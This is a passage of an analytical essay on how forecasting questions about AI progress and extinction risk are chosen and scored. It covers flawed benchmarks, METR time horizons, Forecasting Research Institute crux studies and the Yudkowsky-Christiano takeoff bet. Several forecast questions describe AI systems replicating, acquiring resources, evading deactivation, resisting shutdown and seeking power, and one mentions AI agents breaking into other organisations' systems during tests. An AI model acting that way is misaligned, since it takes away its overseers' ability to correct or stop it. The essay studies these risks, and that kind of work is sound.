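- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can only interpret by using common sense;
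- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress in the game, so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify.

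These criteria are specific, and a typical college graduate could meet all of them. But a team could get a yes by building a system for these four tasks, and that system might be useless at ordinary office work. The yes would then be little evidence about whether AI was becoming general in the sense that people argue about.

A no might also be true only on a technicality. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 or so that the question requires. But developers train large language models on enormous amounts of web text, and an outsider can't easily confirm that it includes fewer than ten SAT exams. Few companies have a commercial reason to test their best model on 100 hours of a 1984 video game. The Loebner Prize's organisers last held the contest in 2019.

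In late July 2026, one question on Metaculus's AGI list had a median date of 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. That date combines a forecast about AI with forecasts about whether anyone will run the required tests and how strictly Metaculus will read the rules. If the date moves by a year, an observer can't tell which of these forecasts changed. A more demanding question on the same list, about the "first general AI system", had a median of October 2032. Someone who quotes "the Metaculus date for AGI" can therefore choose between two dates about four years apart.

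Sempere finds the same problem in questions that look purely technical. Forecasters like to ask how much computing a dollar will buy, in operations per second. Chips do more operations at 8-bit precision than at 64-bit, and some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation while others count two. That difference in counting alone can double the answer for the same hardware. Questions about the share of work that machines have automated are even harder. He points out that portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls. A survey of automated tasks could miss this kind of change completely.

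We can work out roughly what a loose fit between wording and meaning costs. Karger and colleagues give a sample set of linked forecasts that starts with whether AI will be "strong at software engineering" by 2030, which they define as a score above 70% on APPS, a collection of programming problems. They put an even chance on this. If AI is strong, the sample forecast gives a 45% chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045, and otherwise 10%. Suppose that those two figures are right for real strength at software engineering, but that a high score on APPS makes real strength only 75% likely, and a low score still leaves it 25% likely. Then:

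gap in the growth forecast = (75% − 25%) × (45% − 10%) = 17.5 points

The two gaps multiply, so answering the question now moves the growth forecast half as much as before. The value of information falls further, to slightly less than a quarter of what it was. This calculation depends on a condition much like Prentice's: the score must add no information about growth once you know how strong AI really is. If developers had got the high scores by training their systems on such problems at the expense of everything else, the forecast could even move in the wrong direction.

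### When the test breaks before the date

Sometimes a forecasting question is worded well but relies on a benchmark that doesn't last. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system tries to fix each problem by changing the code, and automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. The benchmark was unusually careful, because OpenAI had software developers vet the problems before releasing it in 2024. It was also attractive for forecasting questions, since companies published their scores with each new model.

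In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder describes the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

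Bad tests lower the scores of systems that write good code, while leaked problems raise the scores of systems that remember the answers. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. If someone had asked in 2024 whether an AI would score 90% by the end of 2026, the answer would depend on coding ability, memory and bad tests that nobody knew about when the forecasters made their predictions.

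A test can also be too easy. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what it calls a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and how often an AI system succeeds at each. The system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR gets this number by fitting a curve to the results. In a simple version, if h is the horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

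P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, this gives 50%, and b determines how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer.

To locate the 50% point reliably, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. The table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

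For example, suppose a system succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, in a set with nothing longer. The formula gives a horizon of 72 hours if b is 1 and 24 hours if b is 2. The data fit both values equally well, so the answer to "Will any system reach a 40-hour horizon by 2027?" would depend on an assumption about the curve's shape.

Fast progress can break the test meant to measure it, which biases the results that remain. Suppose progress is fast in 60 of 100 possible futures. In 50 of those, the test breaks and the organisers cancel the question. The question resolves yes in the other ten and no in the 40 slow futures, so it resolves yes in only a fifth of the futures where it resolves at all. A forecaster who correctly said 60% would look badly overconfident and would score worse than one who said 20%. Leaving cancelled questions out of the scoring is therefore unfair to people who expected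 fast progress.

### Is the trade-off a law?

Some questions are both slow to resolve and irrelevant. Sempere cites one from the Metaculus tournament on AI progress, about the number of papers on natural language processing that researchers would post to a preprint server between January 2021 and January 2030. It takes nine years to resolve, and he doubts that questions like it have much connection to any decision. Its writer could have chosen a question that was both quicker to resolve and more relevant.

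James Hansen, then head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, picked such a question. According to Meadows, Hansen offered in 1990 to bet that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record at the land surface, at the ocean surface and in the lower atmosphere. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist sceptical about greenhouse warming, took the bet for $100 and lost within six months. Hansen's bet ran for at most three years, compared with ten for Simon's, and temperature bears much more directly on the dispute about warming than metal prices do on the dispute about scarcity.

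Hansen's bet was also much less vulnerable to chance. If surface temperatures varied at random around a fixed level, and the record covered a hundred earlier years, the chance that one of three new years would be the warmest was 3 in 103, or about 3%. If Hansen gave himself only even odds, his win was about 17 times as likely on his view as on the view that nothing was changing. The ratio would be lower for a sceptic who accepted that the 1980s had been warm, because he should have expected another record more than 3% of the time. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion hadn't changed. He could defend that if he doubted the cause of the warming, but not so easily if he doubted the warming itself.

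Medicine also has quick measures that work. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives the example of high blood pressure. Lowering it doesn't make a patient feel better, but large trials had shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so trials of new blood-pressure drugs only had to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure. Neither this example nor CAST shows whether other surrogates for heart disease are sound. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result from certain heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

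Questions that resolve sooner tend to be less informative, but only a small part of this trade-off always holds. Unless records are lost, people will still know in 2030 whatever they find out by 2028, so the most informative question that resolves by 2030 must be at least as informative as the best one that resolves by 2028. Nobody has found the best possible question for either date, however, and any particular slow question may be less informative than a quick one. The two extra years could also add a lot of information or almost none.

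Quick, narrow questions can teach people more than the broad claims they would rather argue about, because a question informs no one until it is answered. Suppose the two sides have a probability r of accepting the same answer, and learn nothing otherwise. The expected value of asking is then r × VOI, where VOI is the value of the information if both sides accept the answer. A narrow question with a VOI of 2% of the maximum and a 95% chance of a clean answer has an expected value of 1.9%. "Will AI have become dangerous by 2030?" might have a VOI of 15% if an umpire could settle it, but if there is only a 10% chance that both sides will accept the ruling, its expected value is 1.5%.

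A critic who calls a question irrelevant should be able to explain why by giving the probability of each answer under both views. After Ehrlich lost his bet with Simon on metal prices, he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a bet on 15 environmental trends, including warmer years, more carbon dioxide and less cropland per person. Simon refused. He compared it to offering to bet on athletes' performances at the next Olympics and being asked to bet on the state of the track instead. He had a good reason to reject the cropland question, because he expected farmers to need less land per person as they became more efficient. Both sides predicted the decline, so it couldn't count against either. Ehrlich's reason for dismissing the original bet was much weaker, because he still thought that metal prices would go up "eventually", which is compatible with any price in any year.

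## How are informative early questions found, and how much of a dispute do they settle?

Forecasting researchers have focused mostly on finding accurate forecasters and much less on choosing what to ask them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried two ways of finding better questions about AI risk. In one project, it interviewed people separately about what would change their minds. In the other, it had opponents look for such questions together.

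### Working back from 2100

McCaslin and colleagues ran the interview project from May 2022 to October 2023 and published it in 2024. They spoke to 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters. They had hoped for a wide range of views, but 13 of the experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The interviewer then asked what could happen by 2030 that would change this probability a lot. The event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewee suggested several events, picked one, filled in the details, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, usually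 following one path of increasingly strong warning signs. People who expected faster progress could pick earlier dates. The result is a "conditional tree", a branching diagram in which the probability of each event depends on what has happened before it.

A separate team wrote the resolution criteria after the interviews, because writing them would have used up the hour and few experts have practised it. For each event, the team drafted several versions and imagined cases where each would resolve yes or no for the wrong reason. One interviewee had described a "warning shot" in which AI stops many people from controlling some important part of their lives. The final question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country have frozen the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or done one of several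 similar things.

McCaslin and colleagues ended up with 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom had taken the sceptical side in the 2023 collaboration, rated them. They spent about a minute on each question in a first round, and about 20 minutes on each question the team selected for a second. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

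### Nine times as much of very little

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The p-value was .025, so if the two kinds were equally informative, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in forty. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the p-value was .10, so that difference could more easily be due to chance.

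On this measure, a question would score 100% if its answer showed for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The interview questions for 2030 averaged 1.2%, and the popular ones just over 0.1%. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the sites' questions weren't meant to find signs of extinction. People may also enjoy forecasting chess for its own sake.

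The average also depends heavily on one person. The best question for 2030 was the one about AI locking people out, with a mean score of 3.55%. One rater gave this event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 10% of 0.5% is 0.05%, half of this rater's risk of extinction lay in futures where the event happens by 2030. For that rater, the question scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but three of them wouldn't have changed their estimate of extinction and one would have lowered it. Without the one rater, the question's mean score would be about 0.5%, and the nine-fold advantage would be roughly six-fold.

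McCaslin and colleagues kept the single strong opinion because, in a group of eight, it may represent a real faction among forecasters. But it makes the ranking of individual questions unreliable. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two questions, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it.

It is also hard to say how much of the advantage came from the interviews, because McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the interview questions for doing well in the first round but chose the other questions for popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the first round. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best popular question, at 0.28%. But the first round's one-minute forecasts aren't a reliable filter either, since a question that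 had failed that round got the highest score of all, 6.34%, when they brought it back. That question was whether by 2050 AI will have unintentionally killed more than a million people without the world responding effectively. Again, one rater's strong opinion raised the mean.

The method takes a lot of work. It requires interviews, writing, and people to make conditional forecasts, and experts were much less keen on rating questions than on suggesting them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each, perhaps with language models doing some of the drafting.

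### Eight weeks with the other side

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and agree in advance what each result would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately formed two groups with widely different views. They chose the 11 sceptics from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and looked for 11 worried participants likely to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried participants.

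The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. By the end, the two groups' median estimates were only slightly closer together, and the debate may have contributed little to that convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out.

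Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions then went on to a longer round, in which participants spent about an hour on each. All but one of these questions resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the probability that a question would resolve yes and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then used the law of total probability to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the question resolved no.

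Calculating the fourth probability from the other three saves a lot of time, but errors in those three carry over to it. For example, if a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, a yes on the crux a 20% chance, and catastrophe after a yes a 0.6% chance, the probability of catastrophe after a no comes out negative. McCaslin and colleagues report that their raters often made this error at first, so their survey prompted them to revise such answers.

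The medians for six of the questions were:

| Question (by 2030) | Chance of a yes: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk: after yes / after no | Sceptics' risk: after yes / after no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster gives extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
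| Evaluators find AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Declared war between major powers | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person and needn't balance.

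### Popular topics that told nobody anything

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including some on popular topics of public debate. The six included the question about US growth and questions about whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI as they have over the environment, and whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps on its own.

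More than half of the participants in each group considered the growth question irrelevant. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and many didn't find 4% growth very surprising. One pointed out that the American economy had grown faster than that every year from 1997 to 2000. A zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. Another participant wrote that the growth might show that AI was aligned well enough to be useful, which would be reassuring, or that it was becoming more capable, which wouldn't be.

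Some questions scored zero more because of their wording than their topic. Both groups thought it important whether AI would show "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. But a question asking for four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it had no value to the median member of either group. The worried group put the chance of a yes at 65%, and one participant said that such a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult. Questions about AI systems seeking power and resisting shutdown scored higher, though they were about much the same thing.

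### Waiting for your friends to change their minds

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was about the views of people on its own side. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster then put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. The worried group would learn most from whether leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates.

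Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants treat their peers as a source of information. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something surprising. You might also just defer to your group, and the study couldn't separate these explanations.

Either way, these questions are less useful than their scores suggest. They depend on some evidence turning up but don't specify what it would be, so a researcher can't use them to decide what to look for. They are also useless to the superforecasters themselves, since none would update their forecasts if they were all waiting for the median superforecaster to do so.

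They did even less to settle the dispute between the groups. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would have kept the same estimate whatever the researchers said. One explained that these researchers hadn't convinced him so far, so it wouldn't necessarily count for much if they changed their minds. In a typical pair, the worried participant would drop from 30% to 15% after a yes and rise to about 34% after a no, while the sceptic stayed at one in a billion. Both expected a no, so the likelier answer would widen the gap between their estimates. By the value of discrimination, the measure of disagreement used earlier, this was the worst question in the project, and it was expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

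### The best shared crux

The most promising question for both groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Counting both a ten-minute and a one-hour version, this question was expected to reduce disagreement most in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. The runner-up was best for only seven pairs.

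To show how much it would help, Rosenberg and colleagues take the middle pair on this question, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would make them disagree more, because Yael would rise by several points and Blake by a fiftieth of one. They converge only after a no. Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise probability of 22% for a yes, and find that the answer should reduce disagreement by 5.35%. They apply this percentage to the gap and get a fall from 22.7 points to about 21.5. (The percentage comes from the logarithmic measure. If you just average the last two gaps in the table, weighted by the compromise probability, you get 21.7.)

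Even this modest convergence depends on whose probability of a yes you use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, so Yael has no reason to expect the question to bring them closer. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The expected narrowing comes entirely from assuming that a yes is less likely than Yael thinks. The question is a good crux mainly because a no would mildly surprise the worried side and lower its estimates.

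The worried participants disagreed about whether a yes should raise or lower their forecasts. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be somewhat reassured that evaluators could catch it in time. This is why the worried group's median in the earlier table stays at 25% after a yes.

Time spent on the question also made a difference. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, which was worded slightly differently. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk after a yes rose from 0.25% to 1%. If an hour's thought can change an answer by a factor of four, the ten-minute scores are only a rough guide to how people would change their forecasts once they learned the question's answer.

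### Why did the early questions explain so little?

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one early question could account for about 5 to 10% of the disagreement. They suggest several explanations, some better supported than others.

The period may be too short, since in 2023 the years up to 2030 were less than a tenth of the time left until 2100. Some of the groups' other forecasts are good evidence for this. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (88% for the worried and 90% for the sceptics). But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics also placed much of the risk after 2100. They gave a 7.6% chance that one of a list of very bad outcomes would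 happen before 2100, 12% for the following century, and 20% for the period from 2200 to 3023. The worried group's figures were 35%, 3% and 1%.

The worried experts who rated questions for McCaslin and colleagues also found later questions more informative, with averages of 5.9% of the maximum for those resolving in 2040 or later and 0.63% for those resolving in 2030 (p = .043). The sceptical superforecasters saw almost no difference, at 1.5% and 1.2%. If early questions were less informative only because they cover a short period, the difference should have been larger for the sceptics, who expect danger to come later.

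The sceptics' low starting probabilities, which rule out expecting a big rise, are certainly part of the answer. But they don't show that sceptics had nothing to learn. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question and measured it against the most that person could learn, the median was 9.5% for the sceptics and 5.3% for the worried group. (Both figures are probably too high, since picking each person's best score from more than thirty rough forecasts also picks out lucky errors.)

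The participants may also have missed better questions. Their answers varied so much that 23 different questions were each the best crux for at least one pair, which makes this more plausible. A question chosen for the median pair will settle little between many other pairs, so the 5% figure may understate how much two particular people could settle if they looked for a question of their own.

The two sides may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. A worried participant who is asked what she would think if an AI resisted being shut down may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that meets the criteria only on a technicality. One sceptic made nearly this point about the METR question, writing that the three abilities might exist in a very weak form and that nothing in the wording required an AI to harm anyone. "Evade being deactivated"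 could mean starting a new copy on a rented server or hiding in a well-guarded data centre, which is far harder. If the two sides did read the question differently, the forecasts partly measure how people interpreted it, and stricter wording might turn a mediocre crux into a good one.

Sometimes people disagree about what an event means even when the question is clearly worded. The one question in the project that ran beyond 2030 asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The two groups' median forecasts were 43% and 2%, with no overlap between their ranges, and the question was the most informative one for the worried group. But ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither, and people within each group disagreed.

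The 5 to 10% applies to one question at a time, because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes resolved the same way. By 2030 people will know the answers to all of them. Ten independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, while ten signs that always appear together would multiply them by only 1.5. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four interview questions, two resolving by 2030 and two by 2050. If all four events happened, their average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. So sceptics who would barely react to most single events could change their minds if several of them happened.

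Rosenberg and colleagues think a difference in worldview underlies these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight, and often started from the fact that the arrival of humans had been disastrous for many less intelligent species. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists on a well-known podcast, likewise finds that the two sides differ mostly in their causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, and less in their morals. If so, evidence should in principle be able to narrow the disagreement, though little of the evidence that arrives by 2030 is likely to do so.

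### What has happened since 2023

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed account of the collaboration in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which Dai and colleagues cite. Some of the events in the collaboration's questions are now much closer.

The question about novel mathematics is probably the closest to resolving yes. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a computer-checkable proof could contain errors. Whether the manuscripts are enough depends on the question's exact criteria, but a no in 2030 would be surprising if mathematicians confirm even a modest share of the results.

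Going by the 2023 forecasts, a yes would favour the sceptics, even though it sounds like support for people who expected powerful AI. The sceptics' median probability of a yes was 20%, and the worried group's was 10%. Taken at face value, those medians give a likelihood ratio of two to one in the sceptics' favour, so the bystander who gave the worried view a 25% chance should drop to about 14%. I wouldn't rely that heavily on ten-minute forecasts. But few observers would have guessed which group thought a yes more likely, which is why it matters that people write their probabilities down. Neither group planned to change its view of catastrophe much in any case.

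The answer to the METR question is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Sceptics had asked for this kind of real-world demonstration, but it is not enough for a yes. An evaluator must also conclude that models have all three abilities, including replication and evading deactivation.

There is a little evidence on whether the sceptics have changed their estimates. Seven of the superforecasters who gave McCaslin and colleagues estimates in July 2023 gave new ones in the spring of 2024. Two had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and five hadn't changed theirs. This can't show whether they updated as they had said they would, because the increases may have come from events in between or just from working through the 16 combinations. To test that,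 McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people for a new estimate once the 2030 questions have resolved and comparing it with the one their conditional forecasts implied.

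## What if a theory predicts the outcome but not the path to it?

Early indicators can only help settle a dispute if people who disagree about 2100 also expect different things by 2030. But you can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, thinks his forecast is like this. If so, it could be correct and well supported and still include nothing that anyone could check before the outcome itself.

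### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky made the general point in an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He could predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would win a game without being able to predict his moves, because he knew that Kasparov was trying to win and was good enough to do it.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AI online with Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human aims. They disagreed mainly about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth and then a sudden end. He said he was more confident about what happens after "the turbulence subsides", and that AI could do all sorts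 of weird things before then.

He and Nate Soares restated the idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which separates "easy calls" from "hard calls". Quirk collects the book's examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. The easy calls are that your next lottery ticket won't win, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that it wouldn't dutifully serve its makers. How it would defeat humanity is a hard call.

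The argument has four premises:

1. Some outcomes follow from nearly every path, so you can be sure of them while knowing very little about the path.
2. Once superintelligence exists, human extinction is such an outcome. The AI would be able to get what it wanted, and developers who grow an AI by training can't reliably make it want what they intend.
3. The path to superintelligence depends on inventions, investment and regulation that nobody can predict in detail.
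4. There is a threshold, and the way AI behaves below it is a poor guide to how it will behave above it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with a nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes 0.999 others to split on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If each causes 1.001 others to split, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. An engineer who had seen only the first reactor could easily expect the second to behave much like it.

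The first premise is plainly true, but the examples that make it convincing have support that the second premise lacks. We trust the prediction about ice because physicists have tested the theory behind it in countless cases, and because ice has always melted in hot water before. Kasparov had a long record of winning, and everyone knew he wanted to win. Nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything, so the case for extinction rests on argument. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to, and the comparison with Kasparov is weakest on that second point. The book also admits that easy calls can fail. One of its examples is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke up in the air in 1972.

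### Does an open mind about the path make early evidence irrelevant?

Suppose the whole argument holds, and Yudkowsky expects the same events before 2030 as his opponents do. Every early event then has a likelihood ratio of one, so neither a bad year for AI nor a breakthrough can count for or against his theory. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by three founders of the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), makes this complaint in its title.

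In the comments on his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He thought they would both predict the next few years by extending straight lines, which comes close to saying that they expected the same events over that period.

At other times Yudkowsky said that trends might continue or might break. This has very different consequences from agreeing on the forecast, though people easily confuse the two. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, to start by earning less than $10 million a year and then double its income every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yudkowsky gave a third each to stagnation,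 steady growth and a leap, while Christiano gave 60% to steady growth and 20% to each of the others. Steady growth would then favour Christiano by 60 to 33, or 1.8 to 1. Five such results on unrelated products would favour him by about 19 to 1.

Someone who says "it could be anything" loses a little credibility each time the expected thing happens, and gains some when it doesn't. Christiano made this point to Yudkowsky, saying he should be surprised "each time the boring thing happens". Early evidence is irrelevant to a theory about the final outcome only if the theory's supporters adopt their opponents' forecasts for the years in between.

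### Who gets credit for the years in between?

Christiano wanted credit for committing to predictions. He complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people who shared Christiano's views as likely to be surprised by events, which he said made sense only if Yudkowsky was predicting something different. Christiano could accept that their real disagreement had no early test, but he said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that his worldview had made great predictions.

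Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky later said that events had refuted Hanson. He cited AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the language model GPT-3. These systems may well be evidence against the gradual path Hanson expected. But if abrupt advances count in Yudkowsky's favour, years without them have to count against him, and neither would be direct evidence about what a superintelligence would do to us.

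Christiano suggested scoring their disagreement by having Yudkowsky name five areas in which he saw a 20% chance of something crazy happening. Christiano would put each chance at 5%. If nothing crazy happened in any of them, the likelihood ratio would be (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 in Christiano's favour.

Among other answers, Yudkowsky told Christiano to publish his view of the next five years anyway, since he could earn credit for being right even if nobody had bet against him. That's true, but publishing wouldn't have settled their dispute without a counter-prediction from Yudkowsky.

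He also said that once an event has happened, somebody can always find a graph on which it looks smooth. Commenters argued over GPT-3 on these grounds. Language models had been improving fairly steadily at predicting text, but GPT-3 could suddenly do things, such as some arithmetic, that few people had forecast from that trend. So a gradualist has to name in advance a graph that measures something people care about.

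Yudkowsky's best answer was that the economy could grow just as Christiano expected while the dangerous system came from somewhere else. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most of the money for improving transport was going into other machines. You might likewise learn little about an odd prototype "off to one side" from a trillion dollars of ordinary AI research. If so, both men should expect steady growth to continue, and each further year of it doesn't favour Christiano's view. But this answer relies on the claim that decisive inventions often come from places where few people were investing, which historians could check today.

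Christiano replied that his view of superintelligence came from the same beliefs as his short-term forecasts, and that if Yudkowsky's didn't, this was an important difference between them. That difference would be a reason to trust Christiano more on the distant question if his short-term forecasts turned out well, but only to the extent that the same beliefs produce both his forecasts and his view of superintelligence.

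### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky considered bets on economic growth, machine translation, romantic chatbots and the income from Codex. Growth was the most promising topic because they clearly disagreed about it. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky thought such growth much less likely, but he could hardly win the bet before 2045 unless the world was ending. When the same problem came up in 2021, he said that being declared right six months before the end of the world would have some tiny value.

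Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Yudkowsky suspected that AI could improve quickly at proving theorems. Christiano first said that an AI winning a gold medal by 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level", and he soon offered less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano then looked at old exams and doubled his estimate to 8%, because contestants sometimes win gold with only four problems solved and some of the problems looked easy for a machine. Checking these details, which could be done in an hour or so, cut the gap between their estimates from fourfold to twofold.

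Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be capable of winning a gold medal within the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky never made a counter-prediction about the hardest problem.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-medal score. Both systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English, and both solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. At first there was some doubt whether the results met the terms, partly because the two men had sometimes spoken of an AI that existed before the contest and sometimes of one that existed by the end of the year. A betting market on the question eventually resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

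### How far should the gold medal move a neutral reader?

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so it was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast. Christiano called this one bit of credit, a bit being a factor of two. If no AI had won gold by 2025, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. A reader who started at 50% on Yudkowsky being the better judge of such questions would have moved to 67% after a gold, or to 48% without one.

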